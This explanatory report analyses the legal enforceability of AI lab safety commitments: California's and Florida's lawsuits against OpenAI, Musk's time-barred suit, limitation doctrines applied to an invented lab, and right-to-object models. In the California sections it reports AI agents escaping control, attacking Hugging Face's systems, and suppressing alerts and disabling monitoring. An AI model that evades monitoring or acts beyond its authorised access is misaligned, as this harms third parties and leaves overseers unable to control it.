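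Critics have called on the attorneys general to reopen the deal. In California, their most promising argument is that OpenAI gave Bonta inaccurate or incomplete information. He now alleges that the company misled the public about how closely it monitored its models. If OpenAI gave his office the same assurances in 2025, and they were already untrue, it may not have met a condition of his promise not to object. But the incidents in his lawsuit happened mainly in 2026, and a practice that became unsafe then doesn't prove that OpenAI described it falsely in 2025.

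A court would more likely read the condition on Bonta's promise as covering material changes to OpenAI's business before the deal closed, not after. Critics could also argue that later changes cancel the promise, and the business has changed materially since the deal. But a fast-growing AI company changes materially all the time, so under that reading the promise would have been worth almost nothing to OpenAI.

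Undoing the restructuring would be very disruptive now that investors have relied on it. Renegotiating the terms is more realistic. The attorneys general could ask for notice before OpenAI weakens its safety framework or releases a model without a safeguard the framework requires.

### How California came to sue OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had written to Sam Altman telling OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

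A letter like this cannot force a company to hand anything over, so some states moved on to subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced one on 24 August. California served one on 29 September, a month after opening a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

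OpenAI had to respond, but Bonta accused it of obstructing the investigation, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. According to the state's complaint, the company had supplied only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

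OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and the complaint gives only the state's side. Companies often contest a subpoena's scope, and if a company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, which takes more time. Bonta sued on 16 November, 48 days after serving the subpoena and nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

### What California alleges

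California's unfair competition claim against OpenAI concerns both misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other people's computer systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also claims public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, that is good evidence that its oversight was not constant.

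The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Using that disclosure as evidence raises Mowshowitz's worry about punishing companies for honesty, but excusing a misleading assurance because the company later corrected it would also create a bad incentive.

Neither of the two claims is based on SB 53 or on a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework. The closest allegation to such a breach is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the paragraph containing it does not name a policy. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute, so the state could try to add SB 53 later.

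The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Bonta doesn't have to win an argument about an ambiguous line in a framework, as he would over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the nuisance claim doesn't require OpenAI to have promised anything. He can also seek more than a penalty. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and disgorgement (giving up profits from the alleged misconduct).

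### What the penalty could amount to

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than SB 53's $1 million. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI companies would together owe $400,000.

Misleading statements can lead to much larger penalties, because a court may count each time the company made them. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company owed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted violations similarly here, OpenAI could owe far more than it would under SB 53 for one failure to follow its framework.

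OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that every major lab has the same problem. He also told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that don't follow instructions. These steps could reduce the need for a court order about future tests. But they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading, and neither does the fact that other labs have the same problem.

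The lawsuit came after the harm to Hugging Face, but OpenAI is still training and testing models, so an order could correct ongoing practices. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta is asking anyone with relevant information to contact his office, which gives employees and evaluators another chance to supply evidence while the case is open. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

### Florida's case about ChatGPT

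Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 applies similar law to a product the public uses. The state is suing five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, court orders, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's safety messages as part of its marketing. It quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and reproduces social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It contrasts these assurances with allegations that the free version does not check users' ages and that OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's.

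Some of these statements are more useful to the state than others. A court may treat "core to our mission" as vague praise that no reasonable customer relies on. An assurance that teenagers can use a product safely is easier to test against evidence, although OpenAI could reply that "safe" never meant free of all risk. A promise of an outside test for every new model is more precise than either, and a state could more easily prove it false.

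Neither Florida nor California needs to show that OpenAI broke a safety framework, so these cases could affect companies too small to need one. If a judge granted the temporary order that Florida requested in September, this would be a rare case of a state intervening before a release. But Florida would be enforcing consumer law rather than any promise OpenAI made about what it would do before launching a model.

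### Bills that would let officials block a release

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals, none of which has passed, would not override stronger state laws.

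Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let regulators intervene earliest, because a lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The invented lab would have needed that approval to go ahead on 1 March. Officials reviewing the request might notice that nobody outside the lab had tested the model, and could ask why. Today, California's attorney general has to find out about the plan himself and then persuade a judge to stop it.

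Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator could see a launch plan on 22 February and report it to an agency with the power to act, which METR's team at Anthropic cannot do. The draft would also make labs liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

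Regulators who can block dangerous models can't necessarily enforce a lab's promises. They might approve the invented lab's model despite the missing test if it seemed safe, and they might block a model whose developer had kept every promise. For regulators to enforce those promises, Congress would have to make compliance with the lab's own framework a condition of approval.

Giving officials this power carries risks. A regulator without enough experts could delay useful models for months or approve dangerous ones because it didn't understand them. A government could also favour companies it liked. Clear deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce these risks, though they would also make it harder to hold back a model whose dangers nobody could yet measure.

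None of the proposals is likely to help anyone object in early 2027. Like Grassley's whistleblower bill, they will have to be reintroduced in January unless Congress passes them first. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the day of the invented lab's release, those measures would not apply until September 2028.

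## Can silence or delay forfeit a claim?

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI over its founding promises. He had missed the limitation period, the deadline for filing a lawsuit, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

### What Musk claimed

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and had given it about $38 million by September 2020. He argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source, sharing its technology publicly. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the founders had also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". OpenAI replied that Musk had donated to its general purposes, without conditions.

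Reports of the case give two filing dates because Musk sued twice. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya) dates the lawsuit to February 2024, when Musk sued in a California state court. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one, which went to trial, in federal court on 5 August 2024 (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The gap matters because a withdrawn suit normally doesn't stop the limitations period from running. For example, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in March 2021, less than three years before the first suit but more than three years before the second.

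Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Musk's allegations focused on breach of charitable trust (misusing a gift made for a specific charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that Musk, as a donor, had standing, which most outsiders lack, to bring the trust claim.

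Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) gives the time limits from the judge's instructions to the jury.

| Claim | Limit | Musk sued on | Too late if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
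| Aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

### What Musk knew, and when

OpenAI's lawyers had plenty of evidence that Musk knew early on about its commercial plans. In August 2018 Altman sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk didn't reply. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If the three-year limit for suing ran from that post, it expired in September 2023, more than ten months before he sued.

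Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman had told him that the subsidiary capped its profits and that investors "should never expect a profit". No evidence suggested that Altman had told him the cap was above $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, recounts testimony that Altman reassured Musk about the nonprofit mission after the 2020 post. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

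OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's fraud claims, which he later dropped, came too late, and asked the judge to reject them without a trial. She refused because a jury could reasonably believe either side's account. A lab with a good limitation defence may therefore still have to go through a trial and have its executives' emails and diaries published.

The defendants won by arguing that Musk should have noticed the alleged breach earlier, even though they denied committing it. According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jury decided only whether the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim were too late, and the verdict form then told jurors to skip the remaining questions. They did not say what Musk knew or which event should have alerted him. Under the judge's instructions, their answer on the trust claim means that before August 2021 he knew enough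 to sue, or should have known.

### The judge's ruling and the appeal

The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying the evidence was substantial enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She adopted it in a written order on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026).

CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision. Musk is right that the main questions are still undecided: whether his donations created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, and whether Microsoft helped. The jury also did not decide OpenAI's defences of laches (harmful delay) and unclean hands (misconduct by Musk himself). Savitt has a point too, because the jury had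 to judge what Musk knew or should have known in order to apply the time limit.

Musk said he would appeal, but a party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends. His antitrust and false advertising claims are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal sooner. Mondaq, whose account runs to August, found neither a ruling on that request nor a notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) covers an appeal that had reached the Ninth Circuit by July in a separate trade secrets case brought by xAI.

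An appeal would be difficult. Appeals of jury verdicts are "very hard to win", according to Raffi Melkonian, an appeals specialist quoted in Gulf News (2026). The jury in this case was advisory, so its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, as Shari Diamond of Northwestern University explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals court would instead review the judge's own findings, and it would overturn findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong.

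### When the clock starts

A limitation period normally starts when the claim accrues, that is, when everything a person needs in order to sue has happened. California's discovery rule can postpone the start until the person discovers the wrong or knows enough that a reasonable person would suspect it. The period then runs even if they never investigate.

In the running example, it is uncertain when the business customer's time limit began. The invented lab released its untested model on 1 March 2027 and published a safety report the same day, but the customer didn't notice the missing test until 1 June. The customer would argue that the time limit began in June, while the lab would argue for March because anyone who opened the report could have seen the problem then. A court could accept either date, so the customer should count from 1 March.

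Businesses can also give up the discovery rule by contract. In *Brisbane Lodging v. Webcor Builders* (2013), a hotel owner had agreed that the time limit for any claim would start running when its builder finished work. The owner found a hidden plumbing defect years later, and a California appeals court held that it was too late to sue. A lab could put a similar clause in its agreements with large customers.

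When a breach is repeated, each instance can start a new time limit for suing. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a man who ran a copying business noticed in 2002 that Canon was charging him for test copies, and he sued in 2008. The California Supreme Court held that each wrongful bill started its own four-year limit, so he could pursue the charges from the four years before he sued but not the older ones.

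That rule would help with only part of the invented lab's conduct. The lab promised to have each new model tested before release, so it broke that promise once, on 1 March. Later sales of the model are consequences of that breach and probably not new breaches. But the lab also tells each new visitor to its sales page that outsiders test every model, and someone who pays after reading that in 2028 has a claim that starts in 2028.

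Musk's lawyer made a related argument at trial, calling the 2023 Microsoft deal a "horse of a different color". If the deal was a separate breach, Musk sued in time, regardless of what he knew in 2020. This may be a better basis for an appeal than attacking the findings about his knowledge, if his lawyers pressed the point properly at trial.

Tolling pauses the deadline for filing a claim. California courts may allow it when someone first tries another remedy in good faith, as long as the defendant had timely notice and the delay did not harm its defence. The state's Supreme Court held in *McDonald v. Antelope Valley Community College District* (2008) that an employee's internal discrimination complaint could pause the deadline, even though the complaint was optional. A dismissed researcher who first asked her lab's board to reinstate her could make the same argument. She would be unwise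 to depend on it, because a judge would rule on it only after the original deadline had passed.

### When silence is enough

The table shows how easily each doctrine defeats someone who simply says nothing.

| Doctrine | What the lab must show | Is silence alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation period | The time to sue has run out | Yes |
| Late notice of breach | A buyer of goods did not complain within a reasonable time | Yes |
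| Waiver | The objector knew of a right and meant to give it up | Rarely |
| Estoppel | The objector misled the lab, which relied on this and suffered for it | Only where there was a duty to speak |
| Laches | The objector delayed unreasonably, and either accepted the departure or harmed the lab by waiting | No |

Waiver depends on intention, so courts are reluctant to infer it from silence. In *Waller v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995), an insurer refused a claim for one reason and later raised others. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer had not waived the later reasons, and that anyone alleging a waiver needs clear and convincing evidence. By the same reasoning, a customer that complains to a lab about slow service in April does not waive a complaint about the missing test.

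Accepting a benefit is much riskier than keeping quiet. In *Lynch v. California Coastal Commission* (2017), homeowners received a permit to build a seawall, subject to conditions they disputed. They sued, but built the wall while the lawsuit continued. The California Supreme Court held that they had forfeited their objections by taking what the permit gave them. Similarly, if the lab offers a customer three free months to make up for the missing test and the customer accepts, the lab will say that the dispute is over, even if the customer is still complaining.

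California courts apply a four-part test for estoppel. The objector must know the facts, and must either intend the lab to act on the objector's words or conduct, or give it good reason to think so. The lab must be unaware of the true facts, and must rely on the objector's words or conduct to its detriment. Suppose the customer tells the lab in June that it no longer cares about outside testing, and the lab cancels a test booked for July. If the customer sues in September to demand a test, the lab has a reasonable estoppel defence. If the customer had said nothing, the lab could hardly claim that silence misled it, because it already knew the model was untested.

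If a lab's managers ask a customer to delay suing while they arrange a test, and the customer reasonably agrees, a court may refuse to let the lab argue later that the customer sued too late. This rule is a form of estoppel. The California Supreme Court recognised it in *Lantzy v. Centex Homes* (2003), a case about defective houses, but held that the homeowners had not alleged enough to use it.

Laches mainly affects requests for a court order, because it comes from rules judges developed for remedies other than money. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), a woman waited about 18 years before suing over the film *Raging Bull*, which she said infringed her copyright in a screenplay. The US Supreme Court held that laches could not block damages for infringements within the statute's three-year window, but that her delay could still affect what a judge ordered the studio to do. If a customer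 asked a court in 2030 to take the invented lab's model off the market, the lab could point to thousands of businesses that had built products on it since 2027. Laches would be a poor defence to a request to correct the sales page, because the correction would not hurt anyone in the same way.

### The last safe dates in the running example

The next table assumes that the lab dismissed the safety researcher on 24 February 2027, two days after she objected to the launch plan. All other periods start on 1 March, the earliest date a court is likely to choose. If a deadline falls on a weekend, the table gives the Friday before. It shows how long each person has to sue, not whether they would win.

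| Who | Claim | Limit | Last safe date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, if the lab is publicly traded | 180 days | 23 August 2027 |
| Safety researcher | Civil penalty under Labor Code section 1102.5 | Probably 1 year | 24 February 2028 |
| Safety researcher | Other remedies under section 1102.5 or SB 53 | Probably 3 years | 22 February 2030 |
| Auditor | Breach of its own written contract with the lab | 4 years | 28 February 2031 |
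| Business customer | A promise outside any written contract | Probably 2 years | 1 March 2029 |
| Business customer | Fraud | 3 years | 1 March 2030 |
| Business customer | Written contract or Unfair Competition Law | 4 years | 28 February 2031 |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 penalty | Probably 1 year | 1 March 2028 |
| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law | 4 years | 28 February 2031 |

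The researcher could meet all these deadlines and still be too late to stop the release. She has until at least August to contest her dismissal, but only a week to object before the model goes on sale.

### Customers

A customer that bought goods can lose a claim long before any date in the table. Under section 2-607(3)(a) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a buyer that has accepted goods must notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers or should have discovered a breach. A buyer that doesn't is "barred from any remedy".

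Whether this applies to AI models depends on how the customer gets them. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit applied California's version of the code to a software package, even though the seller also provided training and repairs. But that customer received a copy of the software, which someone who sends requests to a model on the lab's own computers does not. Courts have often treated hosted software as a service, which the code doesn't cover. A business that pays to download a model and run it on its own machines is somewhere in between.

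Given this uncertainty, it is sensible for the customer to send the notice anyway. Sending an email in the first week of June 2027 would take almost no effort. If the customer waited for its next yearly review in June 2028, it would have to persuade a judge that a year was reasonable, and the lab would argue that it could have commissioned a test if anyone had complained.

California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act requires individual consumers to write to the company at least 30 days before suing for damages, describing the violation and asking the company to correct it. They must sue within three years. Article 89 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for a downstream provider's complaint to the AI Office.

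Customers who keep using a model after the lab changes its terms may be accepting the new terms, but generally only if they knew about the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company added an arbitration clause to its contract by posting it on its website, and a customer kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that he had not agreed to the clause, because he had no duty to keep checking the website for changes.

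If the lab emails its customers that it will stop outside testing in July, a customer that keeps using the model without protest will probably be bound by the change from then on. The customer would not normally lose a claim about the March release, because agreeing to new terms for the future does not waive claims over past breaches. The new terms could include such a waiver, though, so the email is worth reading closely.

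### Employees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has the shortest deadline, giving an employee 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. The Dodd-Frank Act allows six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. An employee has three years to sue under the False Claims Act and two years under section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

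California's deadlines are less obvious, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 of the Labor Code sets one for a lawsuit. Courts instead apply the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows three years for most claims created by statute but one year for many penalties. An employee can therefore still have time to sue for lost wages after the deadline for the civil penalty has passed. If she instead files a retaliation complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner, the deadline is one year.

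OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang by 1 October 2026. If section 1102.5 protects any of them, it is safest to assume that the deadline is no later than 1 October 2027 for the penalty and 1 October 2029 for other remedies. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would be due by 30 March 2027, though the act is unlikely to apply.

An employee who learns of her dismissal before her last day may have less time to bring a claim than she expects, because the deadline can run from the day she was told. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the time to bring a federal discrimination claim started when a college told a professor that he would not get tenure, although he kept teaching for another year. His internal grievance did not postpone it. In *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), the California Supreme Court instead counted from the day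 the job actually ended for state-law claims. If the invented lab told the researcher on 24 February that she would leave on 31 March, she should count her federal deadlines from 24 February.

An engineer who joined a lab because of its promise to pause development, and who stays after the lab withdraws it, probably can't enforce the promise later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), managers had kept working for years after the company ended its job-security policy, and had received better pensions in the meantime. The court held that by staying after reasonable notice they had accepted the new terms. The engineer keeps her protection against retaliation, because California does not let private agreements override laws made for the public's benefit.

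### Regulators

Delay seldom prevents a government from enforcing the law. An official's silence about a violation usually doesn't waive the public's right to have it corrected, and California courts reject laches when it would defeat an important public policy. Estoppel against the state is possible but rare. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), the California Supreme Court stopped the state and the city from claiming land on which thousands of people had built homes, after officials had treated it as privately owned for decades. A lab that had waited a few months for an answer from the attorney general would have no comparable grounds for estoppel.

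Under section 345 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, limitation periods apply to lawsuits by the state, and section 340 allows only one year to sue for a statutory penalty that goes to the state. SB 53 sets no other period, so the safest reading is that the one-year limit applies to its penalty. In the running example, the attorney general receives the complaint on 1 October 2027, seven months after the release, which would leave him five months to investigate and sue.

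A deadline may be close in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. If the one-year limit applies and runs from the release, the attorney general has until 5 February 2027 to seek an SB 53 penalty. He could argue for a later date, for instance because OpenAI kept using the model internally without the disputed safeguards. He and OpenAI may also have privately agreed to extend the time. But after February 2027 the company would have a serious defence that it doesn't have now.

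The Unfair Competition Law would still be available. Section 17208 of the Business and Professions Code allows four years to sue, and in *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000) the California Supreme Court held that this period applies even if the law the business violated has a shorter one. The state could therefore bring an unfair competition claim over GPT-5.3-Codex, based on a breach of SB 53, until February 2030. But the penalty for each violation would be much smaller, and the state might find only a few violations.

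New York generally allows three years to sue for penalties under a statute. If the invented lab also broke the RAISE Act on 1 March 2027, New York's attorney general would probably have until 1 March 2030 to sue, two years longer than California's attorney general would have.

Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, compared with the three that Musk had. After the verdict, Gold and Delouya report, Musk wrote that the judge had handed out "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could hide it for a few years. The discovery rule partly addresses his complaint, because a donor's time limit doesn't start while the looting is truly hidden. The attorney general's ten-year limit also helps, since the state could sue until March 2029, counting from OpenAI's announcement of its profit-making subsidiary in March 2019.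 It is doubtful that the state would sue, because the attorney general agreed in 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, though he reserved his other rights.

### Auditors

An outside auditor seldom has a legal claim, so it can usually wait without losing one. The exception is a claim under its own contract with the lab. If the lab had promised the auditor the job of running the test and then gave that job to nobody, the auditor would have four years to sue for its lost fee.

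Delay can damage an objector's credibility. The auditor in the example reads the safety report on 8 March 2027. Readers will judge an objection made that week by the evidence. If the auditor waits until November, after the lab has declined to renew its contract, the lab will suggest that the auditor is bitter about the money, and many readers will wonder why a missing test did not matter in March.

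An auditor that stays silent about a problem can also become liable for what it does say. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors relied on an accounting firm's favourable opinion about a computer company that soon went bankrupt. The California Supreme Court held that only the client could sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. But people whom the auditor meant to influence could sue if it had made a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it, and an auditor that lied could face claims for fraud. The invented auditor is therefore fairly safe if it publishes nothing, but much less safe if it lets the lab show customers a letter praising the lab's outside testing, despite knowing that the newest model had none.

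### How to keep a claim alive

No single step protects an objector against every kind of forfeiture. The table assumes that the objector acts promptly.

| Step | Against waiver | Against late notice | Against laches | Against the limitation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | Helps | Yes, if it identifies the breach | Helps | No |
| Reservation of rights | Usually works | Only if it also identifies the breach | Helps a little | No |
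| Non-waiver clause | Usually works | No | Helps a little | No |
| Tolling agreement | Only if it covers waiver | No | Usually, for the agreed time | Yes |

A written objection should name the promise, the departure and the date, and ask for something specific. Such an objection makes it very hard for a lab to argue that the objector accepted the departure, but it also proves that the objector knew about it by the time they wrote. Musk publicly objected in a September 2020 post about Microsoft, and Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited that post at trial as proof that he could have sued years earlier. People who object in writing should therefore work out their filing deadline the same day.

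A reservation of rights lets someone continue a relationship without appearing to accept the breach. The customer might write in June: "We will keep using the model for now, but we do not give up any claim about the missing test." The Uniform Commercial Code expressly allows a party to perform under protest like this. But objecting may not be enough. In *Lynch*, homeowners forfeited their claim by taking the full benefit of the permit, even though they had objected. If the lab offers a refund or a discount, the customer should get the lab to agree in writing that accepting it does not settle any claim.

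A non-waiver clause in a contract typically provides that a party does not give up a right by failing to enforce it. This helps an evaluator that has let a lab deliver documents late twice and wants to insist on the deadline the third time. But if the evaluator tolerated late documents for three years, a court might decide that it had waived the clause as well.

Only a tolling agreement stops the limitation clock, and it needs the lab's consent. The lab has a reason to consent, because the alternative may be an immediate lawsuit. Under section 360.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the lab must sign a written agreement, and one signed before the deadline can extend the deadline by no more than four years at a time. The agreement covers only the companies and claims it names. A customer that relies instead on an executive's assurance by phone that "there's no rush" would have to argue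 estoppel and prove what the executive said.

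## How could a right to object be written so that it works in time?

In the running example, whistleblower law may save the safety researcher's job, and California can sue the lab later, but neither gets the model tested before it goes on sale on 1 March 2027. For the test to happen in time, the objection process has to start before the release and finish quickly. The table lists the parts a right to object needs for this.

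| Part | What the rule should settle | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which departures someone may object to | The two sides argue about whether the right applies |
| Notice | When the lab must disclose a departure | Objectors find out on launch day |
| Deadline to object | How long objectors have | The lab cannot plan a release |
| Deadline to answer | How long the lab has | The lab stalls until the model is on sale |
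| Standstill | Whether the release waits | The objector wins too late |
| Independent decision-maker | Who resolves the dispute | The lab judges itself |
| Remedy | What the decision-maker can order | The lab admits the departure and carries on |
| Protection from retaliation | What the lab may not do to objectors | The people who know most stay quiet |
| Non-waiver clause | That silence gives up no claim | Someone who misses a deadline may lose a lawsuit too |

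Other industries have tried most of these parts, though seldom together.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,138 people. Fashion brands and trade unions responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract that committed the brands to a programme of factory inspections and repairs. Because the unions were parties to the contract, they could enforce the brands' promises themselves, whereas an AI lab's customers and staff usually can't enforce its safety commitments.

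Any signatory could take a dispute to a seven-member steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts could enforce the result. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) points out that the clause didn't specify the governing law, the arbitration rules or the place of arbitration. Alford guessed that the parties would manage despite these gaps.

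In July and October 2016 two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought claims against two brands, but the cases moved slowly. The federations alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs by the Accord's deadlines and had not agreed commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs (Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny, *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*). The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal was not in place until February 2017, nearly seven months after the first claim. The tribunal took another seven months to rule that it could hear the cases.

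Both brands settled before the hearing, one after 17 months and the other after 15, so nobody ruled on whether they had broken the Accord. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* puts the settlements in the millions of dollars. IndustriALL announced that one brand had agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million to repair more than 150 factories.

That is a concrete result, and the Accord has lasted. Its 2018 version named The Hague as the place of arbitration, and its successor had 300 signatory brands by September 2026, according to the International Accord. But if the researcher at the invented lab had objected on 22 February 2027 and waited 15 months for a settlement, the untested model would have been on sale for more than a year by then.

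### Written dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision. They can use "non-concurrence" while colleagues are still preparing the decision, and file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has made it. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), contractors can also file DPOs. A panel of knowledgeable employees reviews the DPO, and a senior manager must then rule on it and explain the ruling. The objector can appeal, and the directive prohibits reprisals.

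The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004 and surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there. All nine who replied said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. People who had left the agency might have been less positive.

Another survey of NRC objectors, which seems to have covered non-concurrence, reflected much worse on the agency. Three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and only 32% said managers had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014).

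A DPO can also come too late, as one did at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. On 15 December 2016, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed it to run the reactor for 10 days with one generator out of service. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then, on 4 January 2017, to 62, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors in the region, filed DPOs against both extensions.

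*Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup Equipment Exploded* (Randazzo, 2017) reported that the reactor ran for 57 days with the generator out of service. The NRC did not decide Pruett's objections until 28 June, more than four months after the 57 days ended.

Pruett lost, although many of the review panel's 18 observations supported him. For example, the panel observed that staff had not explained why they departed from agency guidance, which told them not to consider requests for more than 14 days. In *NRC's Decision Making*, Lochbaum (2017) could not understand how the panel reached its conclusion, and he pointed out that management had chosen three of its four members. Lochbaum worked for a watchdog group and had long criticised the NRC, but an objector has good reason to distrust a panel when the other side picked most of its members.

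In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that employees assigned to a case will now work on nothing else, and that a screening tool will rank objections by safety importance. In two trials of a faster non-concurrence process, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days. It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews are as thorough. Under the new target, a DPO filed on 4 January 2017 would have received a decision by early February, while Palo Verde's generator was still out of service.

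### Stopping work first

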